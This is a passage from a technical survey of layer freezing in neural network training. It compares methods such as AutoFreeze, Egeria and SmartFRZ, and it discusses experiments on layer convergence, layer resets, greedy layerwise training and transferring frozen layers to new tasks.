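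Since the reference model is only an earlier version of the same network, a flat curve does not show that a layer is close to its final state. The layer may still be changing. If it changes at a constant rate and the reference model is updated at regular intervals, the distance between them will, on average, stay the same. Steady change can therefore be mistaken for convergence, as it can be in AutoFreeze.

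The method is sensitive to its settings. In the 56-layer network, halving the number of checks or doubling the permitted slope froze layers too soon and lowered accuracy, while halving the permitted slope prevented almost all freezing. Wang and colleagues say their system tolerates different settings as long as users follow their guidelines, but these results show no sharp boundary between layers that have converged and layers that haven't.

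Egeria reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 19–43% less time when training models from scratch. The reduction was largest for a Transformer that translates from English to German and smallest for a smaller version of the same model. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, took 28% less time on ImageNet. Fine-tuning BERT to answer questions took 41% less time, and the learning rate never fell far enough to trigger unfreezing.

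Stored outputs contributed less than 10% in these experiments. To reuse them, Egeria repeats the same random crops and flips in every epoch. For ResNet-50, the outputs take up 1.5 to 5.3 times as much disk space as the input data. Egeria can load them before the network needs them because the order of the examples is set in advance.

### SmartFRZ and freezing out of order

SmartFRZ replaces the hand-written rule with a small neural network that predicts when a layer is ready to freeze. To make training examples for this predictor, Li and colleagues train an image network to completion, then train it again from the start and use CKA to compare each layer with its counterpart in the finished network. They label a layer as ready once its CKA curve levels off. The predictor learns to reproduce these labels from only a sample of 1,024 of the layer's weights, taken at up to 30 points in the training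 run. They trained the predictor once, with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and used it for all their other networks.

They first tested the labels by freezing layers directly according to CKA. A ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet needed 48% less computation to learn CIFAR-100 this way, and it reached 81.75% accuracy, compared with 81.68% for full training. For VGG11, a convolutional network without residual connections, freezing reduced computation by 44% and accuracy from 74.95% to 74.89%. CKA may miss changes in a layer's low-variance directions, but any such changes made little difference to these two tasks.

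Unlike AutoFreeze and Egeria, SmartFRZ may freeze a layer while lower ones are still training. Li and colleagues allowed this because layer 30 settled before layers 10 and 20, as measured by CKA, when they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They attribute this order to residual connections, which let some higher layers behave like lower ones. Lower layers still tended to freeze first under SmartFRZ. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the general features those layers compute carry over more easily from pretraining.

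Freezing layer 30 early immediately saves the computation of its weight gradients, but the error signal must still pass through it until all the layers below have frozen. This limits the advantage of freezing layers in an arbitrary order. In fine-tuning ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, SmartFRZ needed 7% less computation and 19% less time than AutoFreeze. Much of the difference in time arose because AutoFreeze spent 20% of its training time on this network computing the lengths of all the gradients.

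Li and colleagues also tested a fixed bottom-up schedule, which they adjusted to take about as long as SmartFRZ. On the same task it reached 96.05% accuracy, compared with 96.12% for SmartFRZ, a difference well within the variation between runs. On VGG11, however, the fixed schedule reached 92.35%, compared with 93.58% for SmartFRZ. SmartFRZ also decides differently when to freeze each layer, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement comes from being able to freeze layers in any order.

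### From scratch and in fine-tuning

AutoFreeze is the clearest example of a freezing rule that works in fine-tuning, where the lower layers already compute useful features, but can fail in training from scratch.

| Setting | Method | Model and task | Time saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | FreezeOut | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | About 20% | None or a slight gain |
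| From scratch | FreezeOut | ViT-B, ImageNet without labels | 12.5% | −0.7 after fine-tuning |
| From scratch | Egeria | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 28% | None (reached the target) |
| From scratch | SmartFRZ | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | −0.09 |
| From scratch | Fixed schedule | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20% | −1.44 |
| From scratch | AutoFreeze | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 13% | −2.83 |
| From scratch | SmartFRZ | DeiT-T, ImageNet | 18% | −0.15 |
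| From scratch | AutoFreeze | DeiT-T, ImageNet | 17% | −0.66 |
| Fine-tuning | AutoFreeze | BERT, sentence pairs | 15% | −0.74 |
| Fine-tuning | AutoFreeze | BERT, Yelp reviews | 49% (53% with stored outputs) | None |
| Fine-tuning | Egeria | BERT, question answering | 41% | None (reached the target) |
| Fine-tuning | SmartFRZ | BERT, sentence pairs | 32% | +0.25 |
| Fine-tuning | SmartFRZ | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 29% | +0.05 |
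| Fine-tuning | SmartFRZ | DeiT-T, CIFAR-100 | 34% | −0.21 |

DeiT-T is a small vision transformer. The rows for AutoFreeze and the fixed schedule in training from scratch come from Li and colleagues, who tested them as competitors to SmartFRZ. Wang and colleagues likewise found that AutoFreeze lost 1.5 points on ResNet-50 when they tuned it to save as much time as Egeria, but it came close to Egeria in fine-tuning BERT. Both groups had an interest in the outcome, and Liu and colleagues designed AutoFreeze for fine-tuning, but the two groups agree that it loses accuracy in training from scratch.

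One plausible reason is that early in training from scratch, a layer can change steadily for a long time, and AutoFreeze may wrongly treat it as having stopped changing. The same mistake does less harm in fine-tuning, because the layer already works reasonably well. The amount of training matters too, since a layer has little time to change much in a few epochs of fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 from scratch on CIFAR-10, where SmartFRZ cut training time by 24% and raised accuracy by 0.16 points. But full training reached only 77.5% accuracy, while Wang and colleagues' 56-layer network reached 92.1% on the same dataset. A poor baseline is easier for a faster method to match, so the ImageNet results are better evidence.

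### Sparse networks, single matrices and pipelines

Researchers have since combined freezing with other ways of saving computation. *Layer Freezing & Data Sieving* (2022) applies it to sparse training, in which most weights are zero and the set of nonzero weights changes periodically. After a chosen epoch, the method freezes blocks of layers one at a time from the bottom up. The paper's reasons for this order are that lower layers converge sooner in sparse networks too, and that an unbroken run of frozen layers at the bottom needs no backward pass at all.

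The simplest method, freezing a fixed number of layers from the start, is still used to adapt large pretrained models. *DINO-MX* (2025), a toolkit for training vision models, freezes the first $N$ layers of a pretrained model by default, and the user can change $N$. The stated reason is that lower layers hold general features that transfer well, so the method does not depend on when these layers would settle in the new training run. Besides saving time, freezing protects those features from being overwritten.

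*GradES* (2025) freezes individual weight matrices, so one can stop training while others in the same transformer block continue. By the cost formula, freezing a matrix saves only the computation of its weight gradient as long as anything below it is still learning. Freezing single matrices therefore helps most if the choice of matrices also keeps the model's accuracy high, or if whole blocks eventually freeze from the bottom up.

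*TimelyFreeze* (2026) is a method for pipeline-parallel fine-tuning. In a pipeline, each machine holds a different group of layers, and the machines pass activations upwards and error signals back down. The machines often have to wait for one another, and the ten-layer calculation leaves out this waiting time. If freezing halves the work of a machine that was already waiting for a slower one, the run takes just as long. Freezing therefore helps most on the slowest machine, which does not necessarily hold the lowest layers.

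### What a successful freezing method shows

Freeze Training, FreezeOut, AutoFreeze, Egeria and the sparse method all freeze layers only from the bottom up, so their success doesn't show whether another order would have worked as well. If every layer could stop training halfway through without reducing accuracy, a bottom-up method would save computation and preserve accuracy, just as it would if only the lower layers had settled. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to freeze higher layers for the same length of time and compare the results.

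SmartFRZ comes closer to such a test because it can freeze any layer. But its predictor learned from CKA curves to choose layers that look ready to freeze, so it does not show what would happen if layers that don't look ready were frozen. Its choices are evidence of the order in which CKA curves level off in the networks it was trained on and applied to.

Freezing layers early can also change a network without changing its benchmark score. The higher layers keep training after the lower ones have stopped, so they can compensate for features that the lower layers would have gone on to improve. Two networks that each classify 95% of images correctly can disagree on up to 10% of the images if their mistakes don't overlap. And the benchmarks usually draw their test examples from the same source as the training data, where differences between the networks are least likely to appear.

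A direct test of whether a layer has converged when a method freezes it would continue training twice from that checkpoint, with the same data in the same order. The layer would stay frozen in one run and keep training in the other. If it barely changes in the second run, it had already converged by the researchers' measure. If it changes a lot but the two networks score similarly, the task did not require the layer to converge, and the networks may still behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs.

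## Whether a settled layer is finished for its own task

More training may still improve a lower layer that looks settled. The evidence comes from experiments that keep the task fixed and interfere with particular layers, either in a finished network or during training. In one image network, freezing lower layers once they looked settled lowered accuracy by nearly ten percentage points. But those layers had been trained without the layers above them, which makes a large difference to the result.

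### Putting one layer back to an earlier checkpoint

Similarity curves show how far a layer still has to move, but not whether the movement improves anything. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* tests this on image classifiers, using checkpoints saved after every epoch of training. It replaces one layer's weights in the finished network with that layer's weights from an earlier checkpoint, leaves the other layers unchanged, and measures the test error without retraining. The paper calls a layer critical if the error rises sharply and ambient if it hardly rises.

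Since everything below the layer is in its final state, the result does not include any change that the layer inherits from below.

In a network with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST, the lowest layer was critical. The researchers could reset any one of the other layers to its random initial weights with little loss of accuracy. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 had more critical layers, again at the bottom. In ResNets, the critical layers were spread throughout the network. A ResNet consists of several stages, each working at a lower image resolution than the one before, and the pattern within each stage resembled that of a small VGG network.

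Much of the late change in the higher layers of plain networks is therefore unnecessary for accuracy, at least when only one layer is reset at a time. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the same test to networks that control robot arms, notes that the higher layers of the image classifiers tended to change a lot in training but still tolerated the reset. A layer that settles late may have been good enough from the start.

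Even so, the higher layers are not dispensable as a group. In an MNIST network with five hidden layers, resetting every layer above the lowest at once clearly damaged the network, although each of these layers was ambient by itself. The researchers could reset about half of the layers together without this damage if they picked every other one. In ResNets, they also trained with most blocks frozen at their random initial weights, and with the same blocks removed. The table gives test errors in percent, and its third column averages over resets of one block at a time.

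| Network and data | Normal training | One block reset | Blocks frozen from the start | Blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4 | 9.8 | 11.7 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7 | 38.5 | 44.4 | 41.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7 | 32.4 | 35.8 | 41.5 |

On CIFAR-10, these blocks hardly needed training in the deeper network. On ImageNet, a harder task, leaving them untrained made results 4 to 10 points worse.

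A failed reset is harder to interpret than a successful one. If the network still works with a layer's old weights, those weights were sufficient. If it stops working, the old weights may have been bad, or they may have computed equally good features in a form that the final higher layers cannot use. For example, two neurons in the layer might have swapped roles since the checkpoint. The researchers found signs that layers adapt to one another in this way. In the MNIST network, replacing any layer's weights with fresh random ones reduced accuracy to chance, even where restoring the layer's original random weights worked well. The rest of the network had evidently adapted to those particular initial weights.

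The starting scale of the weights also affects which layer is critical. Training takes the two-weight network $f(x)=w_2w_1x$ from $(w_1, w_2) = (0.1, 1.0)$ to $(0.79, 1.27)$, where the product is 1. Resetting $w_2$ to its starting value gives a product of 0.79, which is tolerable, but resetting $w_1$ gives 0.13. If training starts from $(1.0, 0.1)$ instead, $w_2$ is the critical weight.

For many layers in some versions of ResNet-50, resetting the layer to its state after one epoch did more harm than resetting it to its random initial state. The researchers suggest that the first epoch may bring large changes that later training rebalances. This is a reason not to freeze layers in the first few epochs, even if their features are supposed to be general.

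### Averaging one layer with another network's

Averaging all the weights of two separately trained networks usually gives a poor network, even if both are good. The amount by which the averaged network's loss exceeds the mean loss of the two originals is called a barrier. In a related experiment, Adilova and colleagues tested whether single layers have barriers too. They replaced one layer of one network with the average of the two networks' versions of that layer, then measured the training loss.

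Averaging any single layer of two ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 produced no barrier at any point in training, although averaging the whole networks did. This held whether the networks saw the data in a different order, started from different random weights, or trained on different portions of the data. Adilova and colleagues then averaged more and more layers, working up from the bottom or down from the top. The barrier came from the middle layers, and those at either end contributed little. VGG-11 behaved similarly.

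However, the lowest layers of the image networks were not interchangeable in this way when the networks were trained with a low learning rate and different starting weights. A 12-layer language model mostly had no barriers for single layers, but some of its lower layers had them under the same two conditions. Its last layer also had a large barrier when it shared its weights with the first, and the last layer of small Pythia models had a sizeable barrier even without sharing.

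Like the resets, these results indicate that the task does not tie a single layer to one exact set of weights. But averaging is a gentler intervention. Adilova and colleagues illustrate their finding with the two-weight network and the loss $(1-w_1w_2)^2$, which is a parabola along each weight. Two of its solutions are $(2, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 2)$. Replacing the first solution's $w_2$ with the second's makes the product 4 and the loss 9. Using the average of the two values, 1.25, makes the product 2.5 and the loss 2.25, a quarter as much. A layer could therefore pass the averaging test and fail a full replacement. The experiment also compares two networks at the same epoch, so it shows how much a layer's weights can vary, and only indirectly whether the layer has finished learning.

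### How higher layers correct lower ones

A theory by Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, explains why a layer can stop moving and still have flawed features. It concerns tasks with a hierarchical target, a function built up in layers like the network that has to learn it:

$$G^\star(x) = \sum_{\ell=2}^{L} \alpha_\ell \,\mathrm{Sum}\big(G^\star_\ell(x)\big).$$

Each $G^\star_\ell$ takes weighted sums of the outputs of earlier layers and squares them, so the highest power of the input doubles with every layer. "Sum" adds up the layer's outputs. The coefficients $\alpha_\ell$ shrink quickly as $\ell$ grows, so simple features account for most of the answer and complicated ones add small refinements. Allen-Zhu and Li call this the information gap. They consider it realistic for image classification because a network with two hidden layers classifies over 75% of CIFAR-10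 images correctly, and going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point.

Their smallest example has two trainable layers and the target

$$x_1^4 + x_2^4 + \alpha\left[(x_1^4+x_3)^2 + (x_2^4+x_4)^2\right],$$

with $\alpha$ well below 1. The lower layer can only produce fourth powers. Ideally it would compute $x_1^4$ and $x_2^4$, and the higher layer would use them to build the part in square brackets. But if the lower layer trains alone, gradient descent also makes it imitate as much of the bracketed part as fourth powers can. For some distributions of inputs, its best features are then

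$$(x_1^2+\alpha x_3^2)^2 = x_1^4 + 2\alpha x_1^2x_3^2 + \alpha^2x_3^4$$

and the corresponding expression for $x_2$ and $x_4$. At this point the gradient is zero and the layer has settled by any measure. But its features contain a contamination of size $\alpha$.

Suppose the lower layer is now frozen and the higher one starts to train. The higher layer can multiply pairs of its inputs, which are the contaminated features and the raw $x_3$ and $x_4$. No combination of those products equals $x_1^2x_3^2$, so the higher layer cannot subtract the error exactly.

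If both layers train, the error shrinks. The higher layer fits the bracketed part using the contaminated features. Those features are wrong by order $\alpha$, and the bracketed part has a coefficient of $\alpha$, so the error left is only of order $\alpha^2$. Fitting the rest with the lower layer no longer reduces the error, so the lower layer's contamination also falls to order $\alpha^2$. Its better features then let the higher layer fit more accurately, and the cycle repeats. With $\alpha=0.1$, the contamination goes from about 10% to 1% to 0.1%. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

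For deeper networks they prove a bound on the error of the features at layer $\ell'$ once the lowest $\ell$ layers have trained. If $S^\star_{\ell'}$ are the correct features, $S_{\ell'}$ the learned ones, $U$ a rotation and $\varepsilon$ the remaining prediction error, then, up to constant factors,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|S^\star_{\ell'} - U S_{\ell'}\big\|^2 \lesssim \frac{\alpha_{\ell+1}^2+\varepsilon^2}{\alpha_{\ell'}^2}.$$

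The first untrained layer sets the limit through its coefficient, $\alpha_{\ell+1}$. For example, if the coefficients are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the error that untrained layers cause in the lowest trainable layer is about 10% when that layer trains alone, 1% when the second layer trains with it, and zero when all three train together.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a variant of gradient descent learns these targets efficiently and that several shallower methods cannot. They say they do not believe training layer by layer can succeed, but they do not prove that it must fail. That claim rests on the argument above. Their theorem also requires the depth to grow more slowly than $\log\log d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, $\log\log d$ is less than 3, so the result has little direct bearing on a network with dozens of layers.

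The proof is compatible with bottom-up convergence. Its algorithm adds layers from the bottom up, each one when the loss has fallen far enough, and keeps training the lower ones. The lower layers nearly reach their final state first, then change slightly until training ends. A similarity curve would show them as settled for most of that time.

### What the corrections are worth

Allen-Zhu and Li first trained only the lowest layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for 80 epochs, with the other four convolutional layers frozen at random weights. The lowest layer's filters stopped changing, but they looked clearly better in pictures after all five layers were trained for another 120 epochs. Better-looking filters don't necessarily make the network more accurate, so Allen-Zhu and Li's larger experiment is more informative.

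The lowest $\ell$ convolutional layers of a 34-layer Wide ResNet were first trained on CIFAR-100 without the layers above. Some or all of these layers were then frozen, and the rest of the network was trained. The table gives single-model accuracy in percent.

| Lowest layers trained first ($\ell$) | 1 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| These layers only | 16.0 | 41.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 74.8 | 76.9 |
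| Freeze all $\ell$, train the rest | 79.4 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 76.1 |
| Freeze all but the top 4 of them | – | – | 78.1 | 74.8 | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| Freeze all but the top 8 of them | – | – | – | 78.4 | 78.7 | 77.6 |
| Train all layers | 79.7 | 79.9 | 79.4 | 79.4 | 79.1 | 79.1 |

Freezing the lowest layer after training it alone did almost no harm. Freezing eleven layers this way lowered performance by 9.5 points, and the layers above could hardly improve on what the frozen ones already achieved. Letting the top eight of those eleven keep training recovered most of the lost performance. With 15 or 21 layers frozen, adding more layers on top did not help at all.

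The weights changed little when the eleven layers retrained with the rest of the network. The average correlation between a neuron's old and new weights was 0.96, which Allen-Zhu and Li take as confirmation that the corrections are local. It also means that weights can look close to final when the remaining change would still add many points of accuracy. A correlation of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees, and changes of that size can add up over eleven successive layers.

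### Greedy training on ImageNet

Training one layer at a time can work much better than this, however. Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon (2018), in *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet*, built convolutional networks from the bottom up without ever training the whole network jointly. Their procedure for each new layer is as follows:

1. Run the images through the finished layers below, which stay frozen.
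2. Put a small temporary classifier on top of the new layer.
3. Train the new layer and the classifier together to predict the labels.
4. Freeze the layer, discard the classifier, and start on the next layer.

The number $k$ counts the new layer plus any hidden layers in the temporary classifier. With $k=1$ the classifier is linear, and with $k=3$ it has two hidden layers.

A single layer trained this way classified 61% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but only 12.3% of ImageNet images, so good accuracy on ImageNet requires depth. With $k=1$, the stacked network did better than AlexNet on ImageNet. With $k$ of 2 or 3, an 11-layer network did better than several members of the VGG family, and the method trained VGG-11 to the same accuracy as ordinary joint training. Belilovsky and colleagues conclude that the layers of a convolutional network do not have to learn jointly to perform well.

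They also prove that, under mild conditions, each added layer can lower the training error or leave it unchanged, and that small errors in solving the individual problems add up to a total that grows at most with the square of the number of layers. Both results compare the network with the best the greedy method could achieve, so neither shows that the best greedy network is as good as the best jointly trained one.

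The apparent conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li comes largely from a difference in what sits above a layer while it trains. They use the term "layer-wise training" only where the other layers are set to zero, and they explicitly exempt methods with deep auxiliary networks, which in their view do learn hierarchically. The hidden layers of a temporary classifier can fit the complicated part of the target, just as real higher layers would, so the new layer does not have to fit it. This correction happens before the layer is frozen, so discarding the classifier afterward does not undo it.

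This account fits the ordering of the ImageNet results. A linear classifier offers no such help. Using $k=1$ was enough to beat AlexNet, but matching joint training on VGG-11 required a deeper classifier.

Layer-wise training stopped improving after the third layer in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with moderately wide networks, but Belilovsky and colleagues' $k=1$ network surpassed AlexNet with the same kind of linear readout. Differences in design may explain this disagreement. One difference is that Belilovsky and colleagues reduce image resolution by rearranging pixels into extra channels, so a greedy layer loses less information that later layers might need. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that at least eight layers had to be corrected for the best accuracy, while two temporary hidden layers were enough for VGG-11. But Allen-Zhu and Li's network had 34 layers, and a shallower network has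 fewer complicated features that can interfere.

### Why Freeze Training is a different test

Freeze Training stops the lower layers early and still improved accuracy on CIFAR-10. This result is consistent with backward feature correction because all layers train from the first step. By the time the lowest layer stops, the layers above it have had just as many updates. They have taken over some of the complicated signal, and the lowest layer has already had some of its correction.

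In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, the lower layers are frozen before the higher ones have learned anything. The resulting loss of accuracy measures how much a layer depends on having trained layers above it at some point. Freeze Training depends on how soon a layer has benefited enough from them. Since the corrections get smaller with each round, most of their benefit could come early.

One could measure this by training all layers of the Wide ResNet jointly and freezing the lowest eleven at different times. If the theory applies, freezing them at the start should do the most damage, and the damage should fade as the higher layers learn. The right time to freeze would then depend on when the higher layers have learned enough, so a plateau in the lower layers' similarity curve would be a poor guide to it.

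### Freezing the higher layers instead

In continued pretraining, developers train a finished language model further on a large body of new text, still with the objective of predicting the next word. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* that freezing the higher layers is better in this setting, the reverse of the usual practice.

They trained three copies of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, on about 262 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of Chinese text. They trained all the layers in one copy, only the lower half in another, and only the upper half in the third. They then tested all three on C-Eval and CMMLU, two collections of four-choice Chinese exam questions.

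| Layers trained | C-Eval (%) | CMMLU (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26.6 | 25.1 | 141 |
| Higher half | 25.4 | 25.2 | 107 |
| Lower half | 29.4 | 28.3 | 112 |

Training the lower half gave the best scores in all subject areas, and a second scoring method gave nearly the same averages. Training the lower half was also almost as fast as training the upper half, although the error signal must pass through every frozen layer.

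Guessing would give 25%, however. Two of the three models are at or barely above that level, and the best is only about four points better. If the original model scored above 29%, all three kinds of training made it worse, and freezing the higher half did the least damage. That would support freezing as a way to protect existing abilities, but would not show that the higher layers had finished learning.

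Another reason for doubt is that the model that trained only its lower half ended with the lowest training loss, even though full training can reach any weights that partial training can. The settings probably suited full training badly. All three runs used the same learning rate, and tuning it separately for full training might have changed the ranking.

Wu and colleagues chose which half to freeze based on two measurements of finished Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They converted each layer's activations into word predictions and found that the probability of the model's eventual answer changed most in the higher layers. They also blanked out the activations for part of the text, one layer at a time, and found that the effect on the output varied more from layer to layer in the lower half. Neither measurement tracks a layer during training, so they can't show whether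 a layer has settled. Blanking might affect the output more in lower layers only because the model has already copied the relevant information to other positions by the higher layers.

A second experiment joined Qwen3 layers to layers from another model family, Nemotron. The hybrid with frozen Qwen3 layers on top did better than the one with frozen Nemotron layers on top. Both hybrids froze the upper half and trained the lower half, so the result concerns which pretrained layers are worth preserving and does not test whether it is better to freeze the upper or lower half. The training runs in both experiments used only small models, of about 0.6 billion parameters, and one body of text, and always split the models at the midpoint.

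### When the loss stands still and the lowest layer learns

Freezing higher layers can also hide progress in lower ones. Kumar (2026), in *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?*, studied an idealised version of Muon, an optimiser that sets all nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to one before taking a step, so the step's length does not depend on the gradient's size. With a fixed step $\eta$, a single weight $z$ with loss $\mu z^2$ can end up jumping back and forth between $\eta/2$ and $-\eta/2$, at a constant loss of $\mu\eta^2/4$, while other weights with much less influence on the loss move steadily towards their best values.

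Kumar trained deep residual networks to imitate a smaller "teacher" network whose output depends on only a few directions in the input. This makes it possible to measure, separately from the loss, how well a network has found those directions. The score is that of the worst-recovered direction, so it is 1 only if the network has recovered all of them.

In networks of 4 to 24 layers, Kumar froze everything above the lowest layer. The loss, averaged over each pair of steps, stayed within 5% of its starting value in almost all runs. Over the same period, the score for the right directions rose by 0.38 to 0.53. In 8-layer networks where the higher layers also trained, with smaller steps than the lowest layer, the loss fell by 8–14%. Freezing or unfreezing the higher layers mid-run switched the loss between staying nearly flat and falling.

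A flat loss does not show that the lowest layer has finished learning. In these runs, it was learning features that the frozen layers above could not yet use to improve predictions. The switching shows that freezing the higher layers affects the loss while they are frozen, but not that temporary freezing leaves the network in a different final state than normal training would.

The effect also depends on the optimiser. In the deep networks, both the approximation that Muon uses in practice and the momentum settings Kumar tried disrupted the combination of flat loss and improving features. When gradient descent or Adam trained the lowest layer, the loss fell even with the higher layers frozen. The tasks were artificial, with random inputs and a known teacher, and the results for transformers and convolutional networks were limited.

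## Whether fixed lower layers can serve a different objective

Once the lower layers of a network are frozen, the layers above can compute only functions of the frozen layers' output. If these layers map two inputs to the same activations, the network must give both the same answer, whatever the new objective. In experiments, the lower layers of trained networks have usually kept enough information to predict a new set of labels. They have worked less well when the inputs changed or when the new objective needed a feature that was of little use for the old one.

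### Information that is lost, faint or costly

Let $h$ be the output of the frozen layers and $y$ the correct answer under the new objective. The higher layers can do no better than choose the most common answer for each value of $h$, so the best possible accuracy is

$$A^* = \sum_h P(h)\,\max_y P(y \mid h).$$

Information is lost when this ceiling is lower than the original input would allow. More training of the higher layers cannot bring it back.

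Complete loss of a distinction is fairly unusual, because activations are real numbers and two different images seldom produce exactly the same ones. More often, the distinction survives but is faint. Suppose a feature $c = \pm 1$ reaches the higher layers as $\epsilon c$, with $\epsilon$ much smaller than 1. A readout weight then has a gradient proportional to $\epsilon$, and changing that weight changes the output by an amount also proportional to $\epsilon$, so gradient descent learns the feature at a speed proportional to $\epsilon^2$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, learning takes about a hundred times as many steps as with $\epsilon = 1$. If the activations also contain noise larger than $\epsilon$, part of the information is lost as well.

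A feature can also be present at full strength but hard to extract, like $u_3$ in the earlier four-input example, which a linear readout cannot extract. Freezing makes this harder because each frozen layer leaves one fewer trainable layer to do the extraction.

Residual connections make frozen layers less likely to lose information about the input completely. A layer with a residual connection outputs $x + f(x)$. Two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ can give the same output only if $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ are as far apart as $x$ and $x'$. This cannot happen if $f$ always shrinks distances, so the layer then loses no information. Trained layers need not meet this condition, and many image networks also reduce the resolution between stages, which discards detail. Even when the input survives in the running sum, the higher layers still have to compute any features the new objective needs that the frozen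 layers don't provide.

### A feature that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a simple feature $s$ matches the label in 95% of training examples and a complex feature $c$ matches it in all of them. If the frozen layers pass on only $s$, accuracy cannot exceed 95%. On new data in which $s$ is unrelated to the label, that limit falls to 50%, the same as guessing.

If the lower layers stay trainable, they can still learn $c$, but training pushes them to do so less strongly once the network uses $s$. Let the network's output be $z = as + bc$, with labels $y = \pm 1$ and logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$. While $b = 0$, the best value of $a$ is $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. The network then gives the correct label a probability of 95% when $s$ is right and 5% when $s$ is wrong. The average loss is 0.199, and the 5% of examples with a misleading $s$ account for three quarters of it.

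The rate at which the loss falls as $b$ rises from zero is

$$0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095,$$

where the first product comes from the examples in which $s$ is right and the second from the misleading ones. They contribute equally. But wherever $s$ is right it equals $c$, so a larger $a$ would lower the loss on those examples just as well. Only the misleading 5% favour $c$ over $s$.

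At the start of training, with $a = b = 0$, the same rate is 0.5, more than five times as high. If the simple feature is right in a fraction $q$ of cases, the rate after the network has learned it is $2q(1-q)$. That is 0.02 for a feature that is right 99% of the time and zero for one that is always right. The calculation assumes the higher layers already receive $c$. If the lower layers still have to learn to compute it, their gradient passes through $b$, which is near zero at first, so learning is even slower.

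Freezing the lower layers soon after the network has learned $s$ could therefore make the cap permanent. Most experiments on new objectives freeze layers that have finished training, which is a milder test.

### How far the lowest layers depend on the labels

If different objectives lead to the same lower layers, fixing those layers does little harm. Morcos and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five on the same images with randomly shuffled labels, using the same shuffle each time. All ten reached near-zero training loss, which the second group could do only by memorising the labels. The researchers then compared the networks in pairs, layer by layer, using PWCCA.

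In the lower layers, all the networks were equally similar to one another, whichever labels they had learned. In the higher layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another much more than the memorising networks did. The memorising networks were no more similar to each other than to the networks trained on correct labels. At the output, the networks within each group agreed on the training images, but only those trained on correct labels also agreed on test images.

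These results suggest that two very different objectives can produce very similar lower layers. However, Davari and colleagues' comparison with a random network showed that similar scores in the lowest layers do not guarantee equally useful features.

In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) give a reason to expect this similarity. They prove that, for normally distributed inputs and random labels, the first layer's weights come on average to have the same principal directions as the inputs. The labels do not affect those directions. On CIFAR-10, they found approximately the same alignment with real labels, probably because a patch of a few pixels contains almost no information about what the whole image shows.

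Researchers have tested whether layers trained on random labels help with a new task. They trained VGG16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 other images with either real or new random labels. Before the second stage, they rescaled the weights to their initial size, because larger weights alone can speed up training. The network often learned the new labels faster than one trained from scratch. In a small network with one convolutional layer, fresh random filters drawn with the same covariance as the trained ones gave almost all of the benefit, so the useful part of what the layer had learned was mostly a summary of image statistics.

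With a different initial scale and number of random classes, training first on random labels slowed later training on real ones. Many neurons, especially in the higher layers, had become so specialised that they stopped activating when the labels changed, and so received no gradient. Wider networks suffered less from this. In VGG16, training first on random labels lowered final test accuracy on real labels, whether it had sped up or slowed down the later training. Because all the layers kept training, these experiments don't show how well frozen layers would have done.

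### Copying layers to a new task and freezing them

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, tested whether frozen layers trained on one task could be used for another. They randomly divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each half. They then copied the lowest $n$ layers of one network into a new network, froze them, and trained the layers above from random weights on half B. Copying layers from network A changed the task, while copying them from network B kept it the same and served as the control.

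In the control, freezing one or two layers did no harm, but freezing three to six lowered accuracy, most of all with four or five. The frozen layers must have carried enough information, since the original higher layers had reached 62.5% accuracy on top of them, but training new higher layers did not produce an equally good solution. Yosinski and colleagues conclude that neurons in neighbouring layers had adapted to one another during joint training, and that gradient descent could not recover this adaptation by training the higher layers alone.

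The control separates the effect of broken co-adaptation from the effect of a new task. The lowest two layers transferred from A to B almost perfectly. Transferring the third reduced accuracy slightly, and transferring more layers reduced it further. Most of the loss came from broken co-adaptation when three to five layers were frozen, and from features specific to the old classes when six or seven were frozen.

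Frozen layers also transferred less well when the two tasks were less similar. A second version of the experiment put 551 classes of man-made things in one half and 449 classes of natural things in the other. With seven layers frozen, accuracy was 25 points lower than that of a network trained normally on the new half, compared with 8 points lower when the classes were split at random. Frozen layers from the dissimilar task still did better than frozen layers with random weights. With three or more random layers, the network performed near chance.

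Yosinski and colleagues also let the copied layers continue training. The resulting networks were 1.6 points more accurate on average than those trained only on the new classes. The control had the same amount of extra training but did not show this gain, so the gain came from the earlier training on other classes. It persisted through 450,000 further training steps.

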